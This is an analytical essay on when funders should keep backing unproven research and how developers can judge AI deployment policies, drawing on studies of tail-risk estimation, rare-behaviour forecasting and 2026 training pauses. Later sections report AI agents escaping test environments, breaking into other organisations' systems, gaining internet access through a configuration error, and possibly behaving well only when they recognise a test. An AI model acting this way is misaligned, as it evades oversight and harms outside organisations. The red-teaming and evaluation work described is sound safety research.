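Light check-ins make sense for individual grants, but the results must be comparable across grants. Suppose a funder estimates that each of its grants has a 50% chance of reaching its goal, and a sceptic thinks the true chance is 30%. One failure favours the sceptic's estimate by only 1.4 to 1, while six successes in 20 independent grants favour it by about 5 to 1. The funder will notice this only if it wrote down a goal and a probability for every grant and scored them all.

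## When to keep funding work that has not yet paid off

A funder that has recorded its forecasts and checked its milestones still has to decide every year whether to keep funding work that has not yet paid off. If it stops too early, it gives up the possible payoff that justified the first grant, and if it stops too late, it has less money for better projects. It can use a simple model to estimate how long it is reasonable to wait.

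### What a silent year shows

Suppose a line of work is either promising or worthless, and the funder considers the two equally likely. A promising line has a 5% chance each year of producing its one hit, and a worthless line never produces anything. A promising line therefore gets through a year without a hit 95% of the time, and a worthless one always does. By Bayes' rule, each silent year multiplies the odds that the line is promising by 0.95. After t silent years, the probability that it is promising is

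b(t) = 0.95^t / (1 + 0.95^t).

This probability starts at 50% and falls to 44% after five years without a payoff, 37% after ten and 26% after twenty, so each such year is only weak evidence against the line of research.

People's initial beliefs matter more than years without a hit. After twenty such years, a supporter who began 80% confident that a research line was promising is still 59% confident, while a sceptic who began at 20% is at 8%. Reaching a milestone that promising lines are twice as likely to reach as unpromising ones offsets more than 13 years without a hit. If no hit could have appeared in the first five years, not seeing one by then should not change anyone's mind.

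### The stopping rule

Let p be the yearly chance of a hit if the line is promising, V the value of the hit, and c the cost of a year's work in the same units. Another year is worth paying for as long as

b × p × V > c.

If work that can succeed has a 5% chance each year of a payoff worth 100 times its yearly cost, the funder should continue while the probability that the work can succeed at all is above 20%. Starting from 50%, that probability falls to 20% after about 27 years without a payoff. The funder only needs to look one year ahead, because another year without a payoff can only lower the probability, so work that isn't worth funding this year won't be worth funding next year either. Past spending doesn't enter the rule, so a funder should not continue just because it has already spent a lot.

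| Change to the example | Silent years before stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Payoff of 200 | 43 |
| Payoff of 50 | 8 |
| Yearly chance of 10% | 21 |
| Yearly chance of 20% | 13 |
| Yearly chance of 10%, payoff of 50 | 13 |
| Yearly chance of 1%, payoff of 500 | 138 |
| Starting belief of 80% | 54 |
| Benefits end in year 20 | 9 |

A smaller payoff brings the stop forward because each year is worth less. With a payoff of 40, the funder would only break even in the first year. A higher hit rate makes each year worth more, but it also makes silence more informative, and in this example the second effect is stronger. (Below about 4%, lowering the hit rate brings the stop forward too, because the work is then barely worth funding at the start.)

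In the last row, a successful method does 5 units of good a year until a deadline in year 20 and none afterward. The value of a hit falls from 95 units in the first year to 50 in the tenth, so the funder should stop after nine years without one.

The row with a 1% chance is closest to the long shots in this field. If the funder's estimates are right, a lack of results alone would not justify stopping, even after a whole career. But someone could choose such estimates to keep a favourite project alive. For very long shots, a funder therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as a failed experiment or a change in how developers build AI systems.

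The rule also needs adjusting when work comes in stages, because the funder should then compare the whole remaining cost with the whole remaining payoff. Suppose a team needs five years to build its tools, at a cost of 1 unit a year, before any hit is possible. None of those years passes the one-year test. But once the tools exist, following the rule is worth about 16 units on average after costs, more than three times what the tools cost. Giving up in the fourth year because nothing has happened would be an especially bad choice, since only one more year of building remains.

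The cost, c, should also include what the money could do elsewhere. If an untried line were available with the same prospects the old one had at the start, and starting it cost nothing extra, the funder should switch after one year without results, because the old line would be at 49% and the new one at 50%. In practice, a new team has to hire people and learn the subject, but a funder with many good applicants still has reason to be less patient than one with few.

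### Risky grants at renewal

Few funders wait close to 27 years. The standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the R01, typically runs for three to five years before renewal. The lack of a payoff alone would lower the probability in the example only to 44% by then, so reviewers need another reason to refuse renewal.

One reason may be that they dislike risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 R01 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers from each grant to measure risk in four ways, and controlled for factors including the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

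| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 lower |
| Disruption | Later work cites a paper but ignores its references | 11.1 lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that comparable grantees don't study | 4.0 lower |

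Reviewers renewed grants on topics new to the whole field more often, by about as much as risk lowered renewal rates. But they renewed grants less often when investigators changed direction, even if the investigators had proposed that change and won funding for it.

Some penalty may be deserved, since risky projects include many bad ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that this penalty is too large. On most of their measures it was larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least and have most to learn. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also tended to produce papers that patents cited more, as one would expect if reviewers had held them to a higher standard. (For extreme outcomes, this reversed after an adjustment for earlier productivity.)

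These are correlations, and the study measures risk from results, so a safe plan that produced one hit paper and one dud would count as risky. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, so it can't show how reviewers treat them.

### Why tolerance changes the work itself

The stopping rule treats the research as fixed, but researchers choose their projects knowing how funders will judge them. Manso modelled this choice in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) and found that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate, or even reward, early failure and to reward long-term success. In his model, job security, timely feedback and a commitment to the long-term reward are also essential.

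A small example with invented numbers shows why. A researcher works for two periods. The conventional method has a 60% chance of success in each period. A new method has a 30% chance of success in the first period. If it succeeds, the researcher can use it again with a 90% chance of success. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the conventional method. The table gives the expected number of successes the funder pays for.

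| What the funder rewards | Conventional method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Success in the second period only | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Success in the second period only, with dismissal after an early failure | 0.36 | 0.27 |

If the funder pays for every success, the researcher does better with the conventional method. Paying only for late success makes the new method more attractive, but the threat of dismissal reverses this. If a funder dismisses people early, nobody proposes the new method, even if it would eventually be worth far more to the world. The funder then loses that value without seeing a bold proposal fail.

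The best contract for encouraging exploration can look unfair. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) explains that someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Even someone who fails twice may deserve more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In its example, the conventional method leads to a success followed by a failure 24% of the time, compared with only 3% for the new method. The conventional method leads to two failures 16% of the time, compared with 28% for the new one. A funder that wants exploration should therefore be careful about paying for a success followed by a failure and punishing two failures.

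A funder may have to promise support past the point at which the stopping rule would end it, because the promise persuades the researcher to try something difficult. The promise also protects people who fail for other reasons, so the funder also needs to reward late success. Without that reward, a researcher could take the money and do very little.

### A funder that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, runs a programme close to what Manso recommends. It appoints biomedical researchers for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH grants.

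HHMI's first review was lenient in practice, ending 15.5% of appointments, while the second ended 28.3% of those that remained. Investigators' achievements predicted the result only at the second review. By the study's preferred estimate, appointment increased the number of papers an investigator published by 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

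For the first three years, the two groups' results were about the same. The HHMI investigators did better only after four or five years, so a three-year evaluation would have shown no benefit.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI looks for people who are about to do important work, and its investigators were already publishing more in the years just before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators and compared changes in output instead of levels, but they could adjust only for what they could observe. If HHMI's judges can recognize future stars from signs that a publication record doesn't show, some of the effect comes from selection, not funding. Selection does not explain the increase in failures as easily. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they did not publish more than NIH grantees. The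 study supports patient funding for exceptional researchers, but it is weaker evidence that patience would help an average grantee.

The NIH sometimes rewards risky work too. In 1980 its reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and won a renewal. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended without that evidence, so the NIH might well have stopped paying for the same experiment if it had taken six years.

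### Does losing a grant make researchers better?

A funder might hope that refusals do some good. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists whose NIH applications had just missed the funding threshold with 561 whose applications had just cleared it. The two groups were similar beforehand. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the group that had just cleared the threshold. A similar gap persisted for another five years.

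But these figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker or less determined applicants left, the rest would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing near-winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group still performed better.

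That test doesn't settle the matter. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with data from six funders, found the same gap among applicants who later applied again, but the gap disappeared when it followed everyone from their first application onward. A likely explanation is that rejected scientists apply again mainly when their work is going well, while funded scientists apply again either way. Removing some near-winners can't fully correct for this difference, because there may be too few with equally strong records to compare.

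Even if the original result is right, it is a poor argument for cutting grants. About one in eight researchers in the near-miss group leaves. If those who leave produce nothing and the rest produce 21% more highly cited papers, the group as a whole gains at most 6%. A field as small as AI safety can't easily replace one researcher in eight.

### Interruptions in AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, excluding evaluations and benchmarks, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, according to one outside count of its public grants database. Evaluations and benchmarks received about two thirds of the $28 million counted for 2024, mostly through a single call for proposals.

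The count is rough because the analyst classified most grants by their names alone, and the database may have been incomplete. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, later put its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. That category is broader, but the difference is large enough to make the exact size of the fall doubtful.

The funder's staff did agree that they had made too few grants. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back over the previous year or two, partly because suitable people were hard to hire. The team had also looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Favaloro was setting up a new team and expected an open call for applications within months.

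So the explanation was staffing and the supply of projects. The funder had not concluded that interpretability or theoretical work was failing, and the stopping rule had not changed. But a researcher looking for a job in 2024 would still have found the money missing, and could easily have taken this as a judgment on the field.

Funding has since grown quickly, with Coefficient's commitments in the broader category roughly doubling in 2025 and on track to nearly triple in 2026. Later money doesn't fully make up for a funding gap, because new people must be hired and trained to replace those who left. In the first example, a research line that could be either promising or worthless has a 20% chance of a hit with ten years before its deadline. If a two-year gap is followed by two years of rebuilding, the line has six productive years left and its chance falls to 13%.

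Outside AI safety, Open Philanthropy's decision not to renew a programme for Haitian farm workers was a different kind of interruption, because the funder did respond to results, though mainly those of one season. That work continued by other means, but a small theoretical research group often has no other funder.

### Patience with limits

A long commitment can protect failing work. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that a risky project that failed and a bad idea can both leave no paper, patent or product. A funder that blames bad luck every time will end up funding bad ideas too.

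A funder can release the money in stages, but the benefit depends on how accurate the reviews are. Suppose a funder plans to support 100 lines of work like the one in the first example for up to ten years each. After two years, about 45 promising lines and all 50 worthless ones still have no hit. A review that stops 60% of the worthless lines saves 240 units over the remaining eight years. If it also stops 20% of the promising ones, it loses about 240 units of expected value. The review then gains nothing, though it appears to save money because nobody sees the hits that were lost.

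Frequent reviews also give a funder more chances to end a good project by mistake. If each review has an independent 10% chance of wrongly ending a good project, a funder who reviews once in three years will end 10% of good projects, and one who reviews every six months will end 47%. Setting a fixed date for the first renewal decision avoids this. The funder can still talk to the team and offer advice before then, which Manso's model supports, as long as those conversations don't become decisions about whether to continue funding. The date has to suit the work, and three years would have been too soon for HHMI's investigators.

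Criteria set in advance make it harder for a funder to invent new reasons for continuing, or to panic after a bad month. For example, the funder could agree to stop if another team can't reproduce the central result by the fourth year. Evidence on repeated failure suggests also looking at how a team responds to its failures. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied 776,721 NIH applications, along with start-ups and terrorist attacks. People who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as those who never did. But the time between their attempts shortened, and their second attempts tended to be better than their first, though this early improvement was only weakly significant for NIH applications. For NIH applicants, success meant winning a grant, which is much easier to recognize than a breakthrough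 in safety, so a funder should treat faster and better attempts as one piece of evidence rather than a requirement.

Some criteria should concern developments outside the project. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science (2025)* examines machine learning researchers before and after deep learning transformed their field around 2012, and reports a penalty in scientific impact for those who stuck rigidly to their earlier work. The size of the penalty is uncertain because many researchers in the sample stopped publishing at the two leading conferences the study covers. But a safety funder faces the same risk, since a project can meet every milestone while the kind of AI system it was designed for disappears. The grant agreement should therefore state which assumptions about AI the work depends on, and the funder should review the grant if one of them fails, even if no review is scheduled.

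A funder can end its support gradually. HHMI pays researchers for two years after ending an appointment, so that they can look for other money without closing their laboratories. In the first example, two more years of full funding after the 27th year without a payoff cost 2 units and return about 1.95 in expectation. The funder loses only about 0.05 units in expectation, and another funder with a higher opinion of the work has time to take over. If an experiment has shown that the idea is wrong, two more years of the same work return nothing, and the money should help the team move to another problem.

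These arrangements work best in combination. A funder could reasonably promise a team five years of funding, set one decision date, write down what would end the work sooner, and guarantee a year or two of declining support. It also helps to commit to people instead of projects, because researchers can more easily admit that an idea has failed when their salaries don't depend on it.

### What short timelines change

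Many people in AI safety expect very capable systems soon, and a method that arrives after them may be useless. Suppose a successful method does 5 units of good a year until such systems make it obsolete, and the chance of this happening is the same each year. The table shows how that chance affects the first example.

| Yearly chance that the method becomes obsolete | Even odds that it has happened within | Expected value of a hit | Silent years before stopping |
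|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 100 | 27 |
| 7.5% | 9 years | 67 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 years | 50 | 8 |
| 12.5% | 5 years | 40 | 0 |

At 5% a year, the work is worth funding for a generation, but at 12.5% it only breaks even in its first year. The table is based on a hit doing the same good each year, whatever the timeline. If a short timeline also means greater danger that the method would reduce, a hit that arrives in time could be worth much more.

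Few people are certain of their timelines, so a decision to stop funding may need to be revisited. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a 25% and a 5% yearly chance that the systems arrive. A hit is then worth 60 units on average. If five years pass and the systems have not arrived, the slower timeline has become about 77% likely, and a hit is worth 81 units. Five years without results also make the research less likely to be promising, but the expected return on another year still rises from 1.5 units to about 1.8. A funder with short timelines may want to keep a small group working on slow problems even when the expected return is slightly below the cost, because it may need that group later and can't recreate it quickly.

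Funding more teams can partly make up for limited time. If four teams can pursue a line of research independently, they can make as many attempts in five years as one team makes in twenty. Without a hit, the probability that the line is promising falls to 26% after five years instead of twenty. The funder learns sooner whether to stop, and any hit is more likely to come in time. This doesn't work when the teams would all repeat the same experiment, or when each step depends on the one before.

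Short timelines weaken the case for fixed ten-year commitments. If the yearly chance of obsolescence is 10%, the work has a 65% chance of becoming obsolete before the commitment ends. A commitment to researchers who are free to change projects loses less of its value. Funding stages also need to be shorter, but a six-month stage is useful only if six months of work can produce evidence about whether to continue. Otherwise, the funder pays for more reviews without learning more.

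A funder that waits five years to decide whether to continue a project may be too late to redirect anyone. Deciding in the second year doesn't help with slow research, which will look the same then whether it is promising or not. The funder has to decide at the start whether such work could matter in time and, if so, fund it long enough to find out. Funders should check criteria that depend on outside developments more often, since a new kind of model can undermine a project between reviews. When a line of work ends, shorter support to help people join another safety team is probably better than two years spent looking for someone to fund the old idea.

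## Deployment policies whose benefit is a disaster that does not happen

A funder who waits long enough may eventually see a research project succeed, but a developer who holds back an AI system may never see evidence that this prevented a disaster. The drawbacks of a pause, a staged release or an access limit appear immediately, while a year without a disaster does not show whether the policy is working.

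### Crediting a policy with an absence

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and a policy either cuts it to 0.5% or has no effect. The board considers these equally likely. A year passes quietly 99.5% of the time if the policy works and 99% of the time if it doesn't, so three quiet years multiply the odds that it works by

(0.995/0.99)^3 ≈ 1.015.

The board's confidence rises from 50% to 50.4%, and doubling the odds would take about 138 quiet years. Three quiet years provide almost as little evidence about whether a policy is harmful. They are only 3% more likely under a policy that halves the risk than under one that raises it by half.

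The policy may still be worth far more than it costs. As with research, the board should compare the annual cost with the expected benefit, here the expected loss avoided. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the policy costs $1 billion a year, a policy that works avoids an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If the board is 50% confident that the policy works, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion a year, and the policy is worth keeping as long as that confidence stays above 20%. A catastrophe under the policy would lower the board's confidence only to 33%, so the policy would still be worth its cost if the world faced the same risks afterwards.

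Comparing companies would not help much either. An evaluator would need about 2,000 company-years of data to tell a 0.5% yearly risk from a 1% one, with the same error rates as in the earlier test of a funder's hit rate.

If a developer pauses for six weeks, changes nothing and resumes, it only postpones the risk. But if its staff use the time to cut the next model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, the pause is worth $1 billion on the figures above. Most of a pause's value therefore comes from what people do during it, which outsiders can at least partly check. They also have to consider whether a less careful competitor takes the lead in the meantime.

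Staged releases are easier to credit with preventing harm when failures are small and frequent. If a model fails badly once in a million uses, a full release with a billion uses produces about 1,000 failures. A first stage of 3 million uses produces about three, with a 95% chance of at least one, and the developer can fix the fault before expanding the release. Staging doesn't work if the first failure is the catastrophe. It also works poorly if the first stage admits only trusted partners, because they won't use the model as an attacker would.

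### What a clean test record can prove

By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testers can run that many trials of a chatbot, but at a million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100 failures a day. To be equally confident that the average is below one failure a day, they need about 3 million trials without a failure.

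Other industries ask for far more, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example of commercial aviation, which aims for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Navaie offers it only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the stable conditions and accident statistics that would make such a target meaningful.

In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing alone can't demonstrate rates that low. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and an evaluator considers every rate equally likely beforehand. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t × exp(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours at a given rate is exp(−λs), and averaging this over the density gives

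chance of no failure in the next s hours = t/(t + s).

An evaluator who has seen 10,000 hours without a failure can be only 50% confident of another 10,000. To be equally confident of a billion hours without a failure, the evaluator would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. A stronger claim requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, which is scarce for large neural networks.

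Even this limited result assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use. If 30,000 test prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 300 questions, and all rewordings of a question pass or fail together, the tester has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 1% instead of 0.01%.

Real use also exposes failures that tests miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that makes a model comply with a dangerous request and occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A million test prompts would probably include none, but ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred. Attackers make this worse by searching for such prompts and sharing those that work. Navaie adds that a capable model may behave well because it recognizes a test, so a clean test record could itself result from deception.

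Few people check each other's tests. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. (Ten papers are also a short record, and the true share could be as high as 28%.)

### Making rare failures common

Researchers can study a rare failure without waiting for it by sampling from a system that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, whose output is partly random, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

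One study began by showing how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. It gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, and compared each model's default answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful default answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
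|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the AI model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that never produced a harmful one. The probability of a harmful answer to each request is more informative than whether one ever appeared, but estimating it by repeating each request takes a lot of compute.

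Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that an unsafe version gives it. They drew k answers from the unsafe version and calculated

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of answers that the unsafe version gives too often.

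Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the real model's risk. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, they would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

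The unsafe version has to be more harmful than the real model but otherwise similar, because very uneven weights make the estimate unreliable. To build it, Angell and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference as the model wrote. They kept the unsafe version close to the real model by mixing in the real model's word probabilities, or by switching back to the real model after the first few words.

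Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated sampling to produce matching estimates. They also found that ordinary rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when the same request is worded differently.

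To predict the worst case among new prompts, they used the share F(τ) of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ. If users send n similar prompts, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. When they estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings, the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But most of the original requests had rewordings in both groups, so this was easier than predicting responses to a new kind of request.

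The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems. The smallest estimates are also unchecked, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability of one in ten million. The experiments covered only single answers from fairly small models, whereas the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses involved models acting on their own for hours. A harmful answer is also usually much less serious than a catastrophe.

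### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen so far

Importance sampling estimates the risk of prompts a tester already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set from how quickly risk rises among the most dangerous prompts in a test. They gave each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its probability of causing the failure. They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fitted a straight line and extended it.

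On that line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore forecast a serious problem from a test in which no prompt had caused a failure.

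When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by a factor of about 50 on average and were too low 34% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum, however, found that the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. There are two likely reasons for the low forecasts: the true tail may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or a small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. In the second case, no forecaster can account for the missing prompts if the common ones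 give no information about them.

They therefore proposed changing the model. During training, they repeatedly divided prompts into a small test set and a much larger set that represented real use. They used the smaller set to forecast the worst cases in the larger one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained some. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords, and by a factor of 14 in another experiment that used a simulated grid with rare traps.

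A model can become easier to forecast by becoming less safe. In one version of the method without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. They also checked for leaks later in the reply, which the score did not cover. In 8,064 sampled replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. Most of the prompts were artificial and none of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are promising but not yet a way to certify a commercial system.

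### Near misses and losses in the worst cases

Evaluators can also count near misses, events that would have become disasters if one more safeguard had failed. The expected number of disasters is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that each one becomes a disaster. If a developer has 40 near misses a year and each has a 1 in 4,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly risk is about 1%. A policy that halves both the near misses and the yearly risk would cut near misses from 40 to 20, and a board would probably notice that within a year.

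The weakness is the assumption that the 1 in 4,000 stays the same, since a policy might prevent 20 harmless mistakes and leave the dangerous ones. The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its AI agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This followed a broad review of what its models had done, so we can't tell from the number whether such activity was becoming more common. To compare one year with the next, a developer has to keep its monitoring the same or estimate how much better monitoring adds to the count.

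Where a board can simulate outcomes, it can look separately at the worst of them. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes that institutions set limits in advance on the probability of an unacceptable outcome and on the expected loss in the worst cases, and compare average results only among policies that satisfy both. The expected loss in the worst share α of simulations is

CVaR = (1/|I|) × Σ L(i), summed over the simulations i in I,

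where I is the set of simulations in that worst share, |I| is their number and L(i) is the loss in each.

Suppose a cautious release loses 2 units in every simulation, while a fast release loses nothing in 99% of them and 150 units in the remaining 1%. The fast release has the lower average loss, 1.5 units against 2. But in the worst 5% of simulations it loses 30 units on average, while the cautious release still loses 2. A board that limits the average loss in the worst 5% to 10 units would reject the fast release. As with other forms of risk aversion, the board has to decide whether avoiding the larger losses justifies an average loss that is 0.5 units higher.

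A set of simulations, like a short record, can easily miss a rare disaster. The result also depends on whether the people who wrote the simulations thought of the disaster.

### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers made several such decisions in 2026 without a reliable estimate of the risk. In February, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development, so the decision rested on a judgement about competition. Anthropic gave up no sales or research time by making the change, but outsiders no longer had an assurance about what the company would do in a dangerous case.

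OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other organizations' systems, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's own safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

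A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. (That puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so either that date is wrong or the pause came 18 days later.)

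This pause produced more evidence than three years without an incident would. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what it found before resuming, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access. The company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The danger was real, but we can't tell from the flaws alone how likely a model was to use them during those 11 days. OpenAI might also have found them without pausing. In late October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, which suggests that the repairs during the pause were incomplete.

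On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). Customers waited 50 days from the announcement for a replacement, and the lost revenue is not public.

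Anthropic announced the most recent delay on 30 November, postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted this, and that chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also paused general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that technical staff are moving to safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei referred to "costly delays". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little, because a stock index was adding Anthropic the same day and index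 funds had to buy the shares.

The table lists evidence that could later count for or against each decision.

| Decision | Evidence that it was right | Evidence that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge (February) | Anthropic still holds models back when its safety evidence is weak | It goes ahead with a model the old pledge would have stopped, and near misses increase |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | The new controls stop later escape attempts | Similar incidents continue at the same rate |
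| OpenAI pauses again (September) | Models in training could have used the flaws it fixed | They could not have used them, or equally serious flaws remained |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Better tests find more unauthorized behaviour in 6.1 than in 6.2 | The tests find no difference |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Outside testers find the model's weights harder to steal in January | Security is unchanged and a less careful rival has gained ground |

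Some of this evidence already exists. Anthropic's November delay shows that it will sometimes wait without a pledge, but not that it would wait if a rival were ahead. The September incident shows that OpenAI's August changes had not closed every route out. The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, offers the best test because OpenAI can still run it privately to see how it would have behaved if released. After most pauses, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

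### The objection that this could justify anything

When nobody can observe a policy's benefits, its supporters can always claim that they are large enough to justify its cost. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a restriction that costs $1 billion a year breaks even by cutting the yearly risk by only 0.001 percentage points, a change nobody could detect. Supporters can say that the restriction worked if no catastrophe happens and that it was too weak if one does. Opponents can make equally untestable claims that the restriction delays cures until it is too late or lets a more dangerous rival take the lead.

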